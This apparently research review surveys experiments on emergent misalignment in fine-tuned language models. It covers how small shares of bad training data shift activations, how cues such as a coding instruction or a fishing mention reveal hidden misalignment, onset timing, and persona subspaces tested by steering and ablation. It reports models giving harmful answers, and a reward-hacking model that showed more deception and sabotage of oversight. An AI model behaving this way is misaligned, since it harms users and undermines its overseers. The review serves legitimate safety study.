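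An exploratory experiment from 2026 measured activations and behaviour at the same doses. Its author fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical advice of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% was bad. At each dose, the author compared the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations with those of a reference model, fine-tuned only on good medical advice, on the same prompts. The cosine distance between them (1 minus the cosine similarity) was already 28% of its full-dose value at a dose of 5%, and 45% at a dose of 10%.

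Judge models detected almost no misalignment at these doses. On a large set of open-ended questions, they flagged a meaningful share of answers only at 100% bad data. Claude then searched automatically for more revealing questions, and with the best of these, the judges began to detect misalignment at 50%. Many of these questions asked the model to choose between fixed options in a high-stakes situation and gave it an excuse to relax its standards.

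The gap is even wider when measured by angle. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle between two activations, so 28% of the full distance corresponds to 53% of the full angle. If the angle had grown in proportion to the dose, the distance at a 5% dose would have been only 0.25% of its final value.

However, a distance has no direction and can't be negative. Two models fine-tuned on the same good advice with different random seeds would also end up some distance apart. If that distance were 20% of the full-dose value, most of the apparent effect at a dose of 5% would be noise. Training a second reference model with a different seed would show how large that distance is.

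Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence for an early internal change, because they measured it along a direction linked to misbehaviour. They split GPT-4o's activations into sparse features and found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. For both code and health advice, the feature's activity rose substantially when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%.

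### A hidden tendency or a trace of the data?

A small dose may create a tendency too weak for the test to detect, which would explain this gap. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −10 after training on good advice alone and −8 when 5% of the advice is bad. The probability rises from 0.005% to 0.03%, a sevenfold increase, but a test of 400 answers from either model would usually include no misaligned ones.

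The activations may carry a trace of the training data without implying any tendency to misbehave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of random web text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference in activations pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments", though the text was unrelated to finance. An AI agent that could see such differences identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many interactions. The 33 models included Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

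*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that both aligned and misaligned fine-tuning shifted the activations of sparse features, but aligned fine-tuning rarely led to misaligned answers.

A trace of the subject matter can't explain the Llama results, because the reference model had also trained on medical advice. But the results could still reflect a trace of the bad advice itself, such as its overconfident tone. A model could represent that tone more strongly without becoming more likely to recommend crime when someone asks how to make money.

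To separate the two readings, an experimenter needs a control model whose activations have moved equally far for a harmless reason. The control could be trained on correct medical advice, with 5% of it written in an unusual style. The experimenter would then push both models towards misalignment by the same amount, using a steering vector or more bad examples. In the example above, a push that adds 7 to the log-odds would produce misaligned answers 27% of the time in the model trained on 5% bad advice, but only 5% of the time in a control that started at −10. If the activation change only reflects what was in the training data, the two models should respond alike.

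Wang and colleagues report one case that supports the idea of a hidden tendency. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. In a related result, Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall misalignment rates on their EMERGE benchmark often misbehaved in different ways.

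### Misalignment that needs a cue

Changing the test prompts provides more direct evidence that a low dose can have a hidden effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure-code examples from the original work on emergent misalignment with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the eight standard questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

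| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding instruction | GPT-4.1, coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding instruction, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. An experimenter using the standard prompts would therefore conclude that GPT-4o's onset dose is above 90%. With the instruction, misalignment was already present at 5% insecure code, and most of the rise had occurred by 20%. The instruction alone did not cause this, since the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

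The average curve with the coding instruction is monotonic, but some curves for individual questions are not. For instance, when a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, it gave misaligned answers less often over part of the range as the share of insecure code increased. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key doses to check that such reversals were not noise. They also found that on some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly beyond a certain dose.

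The cue can be a subject instead of a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 recipes, and every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the question "Hey I feel bored" mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Benign training after the bad data has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment from insecure code to about 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction, compared with close to zero without it.

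Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, attribute these results to a spurious correlation in the training data. If the only training prompts that mention computer security come with bad answers, a model can learn to misbehave whenever security comes up, whatever the user is asking for. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 600 pieces of bad advice mixed with 5,400 ordinary conversations, so 10% of the data was bad. On the standard questions, 1.7% to 2.4% of coherent answers were misaligned. Adding one sentence about the user's situation, such as changing administrator passwords, raised the rate to 11.5% for security advice, and similar sentences raised it to 16.9% for legal advice and 22.0% for medical advice.

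If the explanation is right, benign examples that mention the same situations should break the link. Mai and Kaczér took sentences about users' situations from the training prompts and added them to harmless requests with good answers. With these examples included, the rates under a cue fell to 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1%, while the model still gave bad advice when asked for advice on the subject itself. In a version of the experiment without ordinary conversations, repeating the harmless requests without the added sentences did not help, so the reduction came from the sentences about users' situations.

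After training on a mixture, the model has a strong disposition to misbehave in contexts like those of the bad examples and a weak one elsewhere, so it is misleading to speak of one disposition that benign data weakens. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) supports this view. It reports that misalignment tends to extend more to test prompts whose activations in the original model are closer to those of the training prompts.

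### When interleaved benign data works

Researchers disagree about whether interleaving benign data prevents emergent misalignment, partly because the length of the test prompts affects the results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found that no single property of the benign data explained the conflicting results. Lengthening the standard questions, which are short, substantially changed the measured misalignment in both models.

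This is a possible objection to the work on cues, because adding a sentence also makes a prompt longer. Mai and Kaczér have a suitable control in sentences of the same form about everyday matters, such as reorganising recipe cards. They compared the two kinds of sentence after training on bad advice with 20% generic benign data added:

| Subject of the bad advice | No added sentence | Everyday sentence | Sentence about the subject |
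|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Legal | 2.9% | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| Medical | 5.6% | 11.7% | 58.2% |

Length may explain a small part of the medical result, but it can't explain the results for security and legal advice, where an everyday sentence did not increase misalignment. A sentence about a medical problem might also invite medical advice, in which case a bad answer would be narrow misbehaviour. Mai and Kaczér therefore had a judge model pick out the prompts that nobody could read as a request for advice on the subject. The misalignment rates on these prompts were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

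*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* also identifies a region of activation space that predicts whether a set of benign examples will work. Rewriting benign data to fall in this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. The relevant dose may therefore be the balance of good and bad examples in the part of activation space where the test prompt falls, with the overall share of bad data only a rough proxy.

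### Misalignment after benign fine-tuning

Claims about low doses also need a baseline, because fine-tuning on harmless data can produce answers that a judge counts as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as unusual tastes in music and architecture. Of 918 coherent answers to the standard questions, 54 (5.88%) were judged misaligned. A second dataset, made up of correct answers with a scatological theme, such as facts about manure, led to a rate of 4.52%.

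In the experiment by Kaczér and colleagues, about 5% of coherent answers were misaligned after training with the full dose of insecure code, a lower rate than after training on aesthetic preferences. The two rates come from different models, so the comparison doesn't show that insecure code has no effect, but it does show that a 5% rate is not enough to attribute misalignment to harmful content.

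A baseline of this size would make low doses very hard to study. If the rate rose in a straight line from 5.88% with no bad data to 20% with only bad data, it would be 6.6% at a dose of 5%, 7.3% at 10% and 9.4% at 25%. An experimenter would need about 18,000 coherent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5.88% and 6.6% at the usual 5% significance level. With a few hundred answers, the curve would look flat at low doses even though every bad example had an effect.

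If the baseline were zero, the same kind of straight line would give a misalignment rate of 1% at a dose of 5%. A sample of 300 answers would then have a 95% chance of containing at least one misaligned answer. The baseline therefore determines whether a flat start to the curve is informative.

The right baseline is the same model trained on a harmless version of the same data, and its misalignment rate is often much lower than 5.88%. When Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good answers from the same four subjects, the rate was 0% for medical advice, 0.1% for security, 0.3% for law and 1.3% for code. Unusual aesthetic preferences probably depart further from the model's normal behaviour than sound medical advice does, so they are a better baseline for testing the claim that misalignment depends on harmful content and not on strangeness.

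Some of the misalignment after benign training may be an artefact of the judge. The blog post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes Qwen3-4B models fine-tuned on several ordinary datasets. A model trained on fiction sometimes answered a serious question with a rambling story, which the standard judge counted as misaligned. When the judge was given a description of the training data and instructed to discount drift towards it, the rates fell, and only traces of misalignment remained from the finance and fiction data. The same kind of drift could inflate the rate for a model trained on bad advice, so an experimenter should use the adjusted judge at every dose, including zero.

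## Does misalignment appear suddenly during fine-tuning?

Misalignment often stays low for the first part of a fine-tuning run and then rises within a small number of steps. How soon it rises depends heavily on the training recipe. Researchers disagree about whether the model's internals also change abruptly when it rises.

### Why training time is an awkward dose

A training step is a different dose in different studies because the number of examples per step varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used 128 examples per step, while *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used about 8. Eight steps in the first study therefore cover about as many examples as 128 steps in the second.

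Steps within a single run are not equal doses either. The learning rate usually changes on a fixed schedule. If it falls linearly to zero, the first half of the steps accounts for three-quarters of the learning rate summed over the run, so evenly spaced checkpoints correspond to unevenly spaced doses. After one pass through the dataset, further steps repeat examples the model has already seen. The effect of a step also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns each gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and how fast) into a weight update. Two optimisers can move the weights in different directions after the same data.

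An alternative is to plot misalignment against the training loss. But the experimenter doesn't set the loss directly, and two runs can reach the same loss with different weights.

### Low-rank adapters

Many of these studies leave the original weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, alongside them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapter changes the output from Wx to

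Wx + s·B(Ax)

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and A and B are two thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank is the number of rows in A, which equals the number of columns in B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 numbers, and a rank-32 adapter has 262,144.

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds s(a·x)b, a steering vector b whose strength depends on the input x. Researchers like rank-1 adapters because they can follow everything fine-tuning does to a layer by tracking a and b.

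Multiplying an adapter's two trainable parts, A and B, can also produce an abrupt rise without a threshold. Suppose the training data favour one direction for each part, and let p and q be how far A and B have moved in those directions. The adapter's effect is proportional to pq. Under plain gradient descent, each part grows at a rate proportional to the other. B normally starts at zero and A at small random values, so let q start at 0 and p at 0.01. If the growth rate is 1/40 per step, pq is 0.0002 at step 40, 0.001 at step 80, 0.01 at step 120, 0.07 at step 160 and 0.55 at step 200. On a plot, the model would seem to learn the direction between steps 150 and 200, although the data's pull stayed constant. Adam, the most common optimiser, rescales its updates and would make the rise more gradual.

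### The evidence from 2025

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used rank-1 adapters to look for the moment when misalignment begins. They found that the model learns a misalignment direction within a narrow window of steps, in which the adapter's vector turns sharply. Rao and colleagues describe how to measure the turn. Take the vector v at step t and at the steps five before and five after, and compute the cosine similarity between

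v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ and v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ

The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn at step t, and 1 if it doubles back. For example, a path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0) gives −1, and one that ends at (1, 1) instead gives 0. A peak therefore shows that the weights started moving in a different direction, but not whether behaviour changed at the same time.

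Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for the change in the model's outputs instead. Their method uses a statistical measure of dissimilarity to compare the distribution of outputs before and after each candidate step. If the outputs change quickly, the dissimilarity has a narrow peak at that step. This part of the method doesn't require a definition of misalignment, so it can detect any kind of change in the outputs.

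To find out what had changed, the researchers wrote measures of behaviour in plain English, such as how aligned or wordy an answer is, and had a judge model apply them to the outputs. For each measure, they divided the dissimilarity of the judge's verdicts by the dissimilarity of the full outputs to get the share of the change that the measure captures.

For example, suppose that before a transition 90% of answers are long and aligned and 10% are short and aligned. Afterwards, 10% are long and aligned, 87% are short and aligned, and 3% are short and misaligned. A common measure of dissimilarity is half the sum of the absolute differences between the before and after percentages, which is 80%. Comparing only the lengths also gives 80%, while comparing only alignment gives 3%. Length therefore captures the whole change and alignment about 4% of it. These shares can add up to more than 100%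 because the two aspects overlap.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for about 3% of the total change in Arnold and Lörch's results, and that it degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden change in a model's outputs may therefore be mostly a change in how it writes. The misalignment can still be important, because a rare behaviour contributes little to the total however harmful it is.

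Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later than the peak in gradient size. The gradient measures how strongly the training data are pushing on the weights, and behaviour depends on the accumulated effect of those pushes. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that could explain the delay. In its simplest form, with S as the probability of an aligned answer, one update changes S by

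ΔS ≈ S(1 − S) × force

The force depends on the data and the model's current outputs. With a constant force, the formula gives an S-shaped curve. The same force changes behaviour about 25 times as fast when half of the answers are misaligned as when 1% are, so behaviour can change fastest well after the force has started to weaken.

### How late does misalignment begin?

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the broadest evidence on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each. A judge model scored the models' completions of 240 sentences from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model did not score significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart.

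Misalignment developed in seven combinations of model and seed. In each, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36 of 40, when the model had learned 75% to 100% of the coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has mastered the task.

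The onset of misalignment is described as late, but it is late only relative to how much the model has learned. It came about halfway through the training steps, with the last safe step averaging 21 of 40. The apparent threshold may also be an artifact of sample size, because the onset is defined as the point where a difference becomes significant with 720 completions per model. A larger sample would have detected a gradual rise earlier.

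The timing also depended on the training data. Misalignment began at 38.6% progress on average after training on reckless medical advice, compared with 93% for code. This may be because the test sentences concern harm and safety, and the medical data trains the model on these topics directly. An early onset can therefore reflect the test's similarity to the training data rather than a greater disposition to become misaligned.

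*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives another reason for caution about sudden jumps. It examines fine-tuning meant to make a correct word outrank a near-synonym, using a measure that combines the model's predictions with the geometry of its token embeddings, the stored lists of numbers that represent tokens. This measure jumped sharply even with adapters that left the embeddings unchanged, so the study attributes the jumps to the final step that turns logits into probabilities. The result rules out a sudden change in the embeddings but not elsewhere in the model, because the adapters were changing other weights at the same time.

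### The "Emergent Mirage" challenge

Rao and colleagues set out to replicate Turner and colleagues' work and test whether a model could switch back and forth between alignment and misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training had three phases of about 700 steps, ordered either bad-good-bad or good-bad-good. They ran both orders with a rank-32 adapter and also used a rank-1 adapter. They measured behaviour with the standard test, using 400 answers per checkpoint.

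At first, the results seemed to show abrupt changes. The misalignment rate jumped early in training on bad data and fell sharply after five steps (40 examples) of good data. When the bad data returned, the model stayed aligned, as if the good data had made it resistant.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the training, the second round of bad data did make the model misaligned again, so the immunity had depended on length. The model may have learned to associate long answers with safe advice and short ones with risky advice. If so, its advice may have stayed safe after the good phase because it was answering the test questions at length. Rao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

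They also conclude that the rapid realignment was largely an artefact. The evidence for this is weaker, because they mainly describe renewed misalignment in the corrected runs and give no new figure for how many good examples realignment took. Length is also a less obvious explanation for the quick realignment that Wang and colleagues achieved with secure code.

Rao and colleagues also challenge the internal signs of a transition. In the first bad phase, the turning measure spiked near step 200, as expected from the earlier work, but they found no matching change in misalignment. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. Gradient size had no clear peak except one near step 200, which they regard as spurious.

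These results show that a sharp turn in the adapter is not a reliable sign that misalignment is starting, but they don't show that the original transition was an illusion. As reported, the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates come from the rank-32 adapter, so the two measurements are from different runs. The evidence also comes from one model and mainly one dataset, although Rao and colleagues mention similar trends with medical advice. They accept that emergent misalignment exists but dispute the claim that it is a robust and stable change in the model.

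### Does the jump belong to the model or the recipe?

If a jump in misalignment reflected a fixed property of the model, changing the training setup should not move it much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the conference abstract). Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others restarted it or raised and lowered it in cycles.

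Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest alignment advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but only about 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or more, so most of the larger gap was noise. They found no schedule that was clearly better for learning the same data. In most of their other experiments, which covered several models and datasets, misalignment increased roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss.

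If misalignment follows the loss, it will appear to jump whenever the loss drops quickly, and the jump will come earlier under a schedule that reaches a given loss sooner. This could explain some sudden rises, but the explanation is incomplete because the correlation between loss and alignment across schedules varied from 0.51 on 200 everyday questions to 0.84 on 320 questions about harm. The schedule comparison also covers only one model and one dataset.

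The relationship between training loss and misalignment depends on the optimiser. In a LessWrong post, Jason summarises experiments with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney that combined four sizes of Qwen3 with four optimisers, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes. The misalignment rate varied sevenfold between optimisers, with Muon lowest and Lion highest, and the optimisers still differed when runs had the same training loss. By contrast, the learning rate and batch size seemed to affect misalignment only through the final loss, which agrees with the results on schedules.

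The optimisers' results differ partly because they use the adapter differently. An adapter's change to the weights is a sum of changes in separate directions. Adam and Lion put most of the change into a few directions, while Muon spreads it almost evenly. When Jason and colleagues penalised concentrated updates, Adam and Lion produced much less misalignment with almost no increase in training loss, and Adam produced none on insecure code. Plain gradient descent (SGD) doesn't fit this explanation. It had the most concentrated updates but far better alignment than the others, and the penalty made its alignment worse. Its training loss was also much higher, so it may have learned less.

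Whether misalignment appears can depend on whether the model is trained with an adapter. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code for 750 steps. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights instead, with the same data and number of steps, 0.3% were. Full fine-tuning used twice the learning rate, so a lower nominal dose can't easily explain the lower rate of misalignment, although the two methods may need different learning rates. The result does not extend to all data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 19% of the model's answers misaligned.

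It is less clear how the choice of model affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice), and on code only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Jason and colleagues compared 12 models from 270 million to 235 billion parameters and found roughly the same rate of misalignment in all those above 1 billion. The two groups used different tests and datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein also set a separate learning rate for each model. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. So part of an apparent difference between models could come from the learning rates.

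Most of these comparisons are between finished runs, so they are better evidence of how much misalignment a recipe produces than of when it starts. But a recipe that leaves a model with almost no misalignment at step 750 has at least delayed the onset past that step. The onset step therefore depends on both the model and the recipe. To attribute it to the model alone, an experimenter would have to show that onset occurs at the same loss under several learning rates and optimisers.

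### Reversing the dose

So far the dose has only increased. Reversing it tests for hysteresis, the dependence of a model's state on its history. If only the current dose matters, behaviour should follow the same curve as the dose decreases. This test has an advantage over a one-way curve because a scoring rule can create an artificial threshold but can't by itself produce a consistent difference between two models in the same state.

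Experimenters can't undo a training step by running another one, so they retrain the model on good data instead, which has effects of its own. Rao and colleagues saw what looked like a striking case of hysteresis until they corrected for the effect of the good answers' length.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) ran a direct test in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. The dose was β, which Pollanen treats as the pressure to fit the preferences. That label is debatable, because in the usual derivation a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01. On average across three logic questions, the first group favoured the correct answer by 0.29 in log-probability, and the second favoured the wrong answer by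 0.12.

Both groups ended at the same setting, but the second had twice as much training. The experiment lacked a control group that spent all 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the difference could come from the extra steps rather than the exposure to a higher β. Each group also had only five seeds, the p-value was 0.03 or 0.06 depending on the statistical test, and the questions measured reasoning, not misalignment.

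Huang and colleagues applied the idea to misalignment. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B on misaligned answers for various numbers of steps, then on benign answers, then on the misaligned answers again. Benign training reduced misalignment within a few steps, however long the first stage had lasted. They started the third stage from checkpoints where the model's misalignment rate was as close as possible to its original value. The longer a model had trained on misaligned answers in the first stage, the faster it became misaligned again.

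This is the opposite of the immunity that Rao and colleagues first observed, but it agrees with their corrected result that a realigned model can become misaligned again. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to be safe, made them unsafe and trained them to be safe again, and when they trained models to write positive or negative text. They attribute the pattern to a trace that the first stage leaves in how the model distributes probability within the set of aligned answers and within the set of misaligned ones. This trace can remain even after the total probability of a misaligned answer returns to its original level.

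Matching models on their rate of misaligned answers is a weak check when that rate is near zero. Suppose one model has log-odds of −10 for a misaligned answer and another, with a longer first stage, has −7. Their rates are 0.005% and 0.09%, too close to distinguish with a few hundred answers. If each step of retraining adds 0.1 to the log-odds, the first model needs 100 steps to reach even odds and the second only 70. The second model would return to misalignment faster because the benign training had not fully undone the first stage, and no deeper trace would be needed to explain the difference. Computing the probabilities of fixed misaligned answers before the third stage would help distinguish these explanations.

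## Can a curve show that the disposition existed before the intervention?

A dose-response curve can show that a model already had a structure able to produce a behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that the model already tended to behave that way. The most direct experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which narrow training data has broad effects. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about why this happens.

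### What each hypothesis predicts

On one hypothesis, fine-tuning draws on a structure that the model already has, such as a direction for reckless or malicious speakers. On the other, it builds a new one. The steering part of Bigelow and colleagues' formula shows how the steering curves should differ. Let x be how far the activations have moved along a direction from their normal position, and w how strongly the later layers respond to that movement:

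log-odds of the behaviour = b + wx

Steering at a dose m adds m to x, so the original model reaches a chosen level L at an onset dose of (L − b)/w. If b is −6 and w is 20, a dose of 0.3 brings the log-odds to zero, which is a probability of 50%.

If fine-tuning uses existing structure, it changes x and leaves w unchanged. A shift of 0.2 in x would raise the unsteered probability to 12%, and the fine-tuned model would need a further dose of only 0.1 to reach 50%. If fine-tuning creates the structure, w is close to zero before fine-tuning, so steering the original model along the same direction has no effect at any dose.

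| Measurement | Existing structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| Onset dose in the original model | Within the range where answers stay coherent | None before the model breaks down |
| Slope after fine-tuning | About the same as before | Much steeper than before |
| Specificity in the original model | The trait's direction works and random ones don't | The trait's direction does no better than random ones |
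| Transfer | A direction from one fine-tuned model works in the original and in its other fine-tuned versions | A direction works mainly in the model it came from |

A large w does not imply a high b, so a model can have the structure but almost no tendency to use it. Fine-tuning may also produce the behavior without relying on a usable structure. Steering the original model therefore can't settle the question by itself. An experimenter also has to test what fine-tuning does when the structure is unavailable.

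### A subspace from an unmodified model

Researchers usually extract misalignment directions from models that are already misaligned, which leaves open whether the directions existed before the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) instead started from an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model answered questions about medicine, finance, sport and code. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The answer's wording was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the descriptions.

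For each subject, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which together form a subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.801), but about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, which suggests that the reckless writer is more than a style.

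Nadaf saved a version of the subspace for three middle layers before training any of the models in the experiment. To inject it, Nadaf added its leading direction to the unmodified model's activations at those layers. The dose is a fraction of the typical activation size. Each row covers 700 answers per direction, with misalignment rates averaged over 83 questions:

| Dose | Misaligned, persona direction | Coherent, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction |
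|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

The share of misaligned answers drops at a dose of 0.50 because garbled answers can't count as misaligned, and fewer than one answer in twenty was still coherent. Of the coherent answers, 87% were misaligned, so the drop is not a recovery. Nadaf had set 0.30 as the highest dose for the main analysis before running the experiment.

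The log-odds show little sign of a threshold near 0.20, although the rise looks like one. They increase by 1.4 between doses of 0.20 and 0.25 and by 1.2 between 0.25 and 0.30. The increase from 0.15 to 0.20 is 3.0, but the 0.3% rate at 0.15 corresponds to only about two answers. The curve's exact heights also depend on how answers are averaged and which ones are included. When Nadaf averaged over answers instead of questions, and included answers close to the subject of the training data, the rate for the same text at the highest dose was 58.3%.

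The onset and specificity of the response in these results fit the existing-structure hypothesis. The unmodified model responded strongly to the persona direction while still writing coherently, and it did not respond to the random direction. The control would be stronger with more than one random direction.

### Does fine-tuning need the subspace?

To find out whether fine-tuning uses this structure, Nadaf made it unavailable during training. At each of the three layers, the experiment removed the part of the activations h that lay in the subspace:

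h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the subspace's directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If the only direction were (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Nadaf lifted the restriction before testing, so the results reflect what the weights learned without the subspace.

Ordinary fine-tuning on reckless financial advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. With the subspace removed, none of the 2,100 answers across three training seeds were misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

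However, the share of answers giving reckless financial advice also fell from 90.2% to zero, although Nadaf had required in advance that it fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The restricted model may never have learned the narrow lesson, in which case there was nothing to generalise. As Nadaf acknowledges, the removal might have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace did.

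Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar experiment in which the model kept the narrow skill. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 adapter while removing a misalignment direction. Of the coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code at nearly the same rate (8.0% against 10.4%). This is better evidence that broad misalignment depends on the direction, but the dependence is only partial.

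The subspace also seems to matter more for acquiring misalignment than for expressing it. When Nadaf removed it from an already misaligned model during inference, misalignment fell by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may not depend on this subspace, or removing it at three layers may not be enough to eliminate its effect.

### What the first training step predicts

If the structure exists beforehand, the first update should already push the model towards misalignment. Nadaf tested this with a margin, the log-probability of a prewritten misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Over 75 questions, Nadaf compared the first step of training on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as educational. The insecure version raised the margin more on 69% of the questions, and the difference was about 7% of the rise that both versions shared.

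The calculated effect on each question also predicted how much its margin moved during training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 at checkpoints up to step 375. The later checkpoints add little evidence of long-range prediction, because the margin had almost stopped moving by the first one. For insecure code, the average rise was 37.4 at step 20 and 39.5 at step 375, so about 95% of it happened in the first 20 steps.

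The forecast is also not specific to harmful data. The first step on either the insecure code or the educational version predicted the effects of training on the other nearly as well as it predicted its own, and a step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misalignment slightly more than a step on insecure code did. The calculation mostly shows which questions the model's answers change easily on. Judged answers didn't show the expected difference between the two versions either. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The small difference at the first step is evidence of an early effect, but it is not enough to show that the whole disposition existed before training.

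### Removal or suppression?

Steering can also test whether an edit has deleted a disposition or only suppressed it, since either could make the model behave well. If the underlying structure is gone, bringing the behaviour back should take a larger dose and the response should be flatter, whereas an intact structure should give much the same curve as before the edit.

Nadaf edited the unmodified Qwen model so that six of its weight matrices could no longer write into the persona subspace, then injected the persona direction at five doses from 0 to 0.30. The onset dose, the smallest that raised the average margin at least 4 above the same model's unsteered value, was 0.15 with and without the edit. The edited model's slope was 1.21 times the original's (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37). A random direction never reached onset. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model,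 about 97% of what they captured lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

The edit therefore failed to remove the structure, but the design made an unchanged curve likely. The edit stopped certain matrices from writing into the subspace, but the injection wrote into it directly, and the later layers that respond to its contents were unchanged. In the formula, the onset dose measured from each model's own baseline is 4/w, so the test can detect a change in w but not in b. An edit could make misalignment much rarer in ordinary use and still fail this test.

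This makes the relapse test a demanding check on claims of removal, but it measures everyday safety poorly. Nadaf's version is also limited because it used only log-probabilities and edited a model that had never been misaligned. Judges had found 0.3% of the unedited model's answers misaligned at the onset dose of 0.15.

### Transplanting a direction

Testing the prediction about transfer requires more than one model. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a misaligned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. They built each direction in the usual way, from misaligned and aligned answers. They transferred directions both ways between the two branches of the Qwen2.5-32B family, for example from a fine-tuned instruct model into the raw base model.

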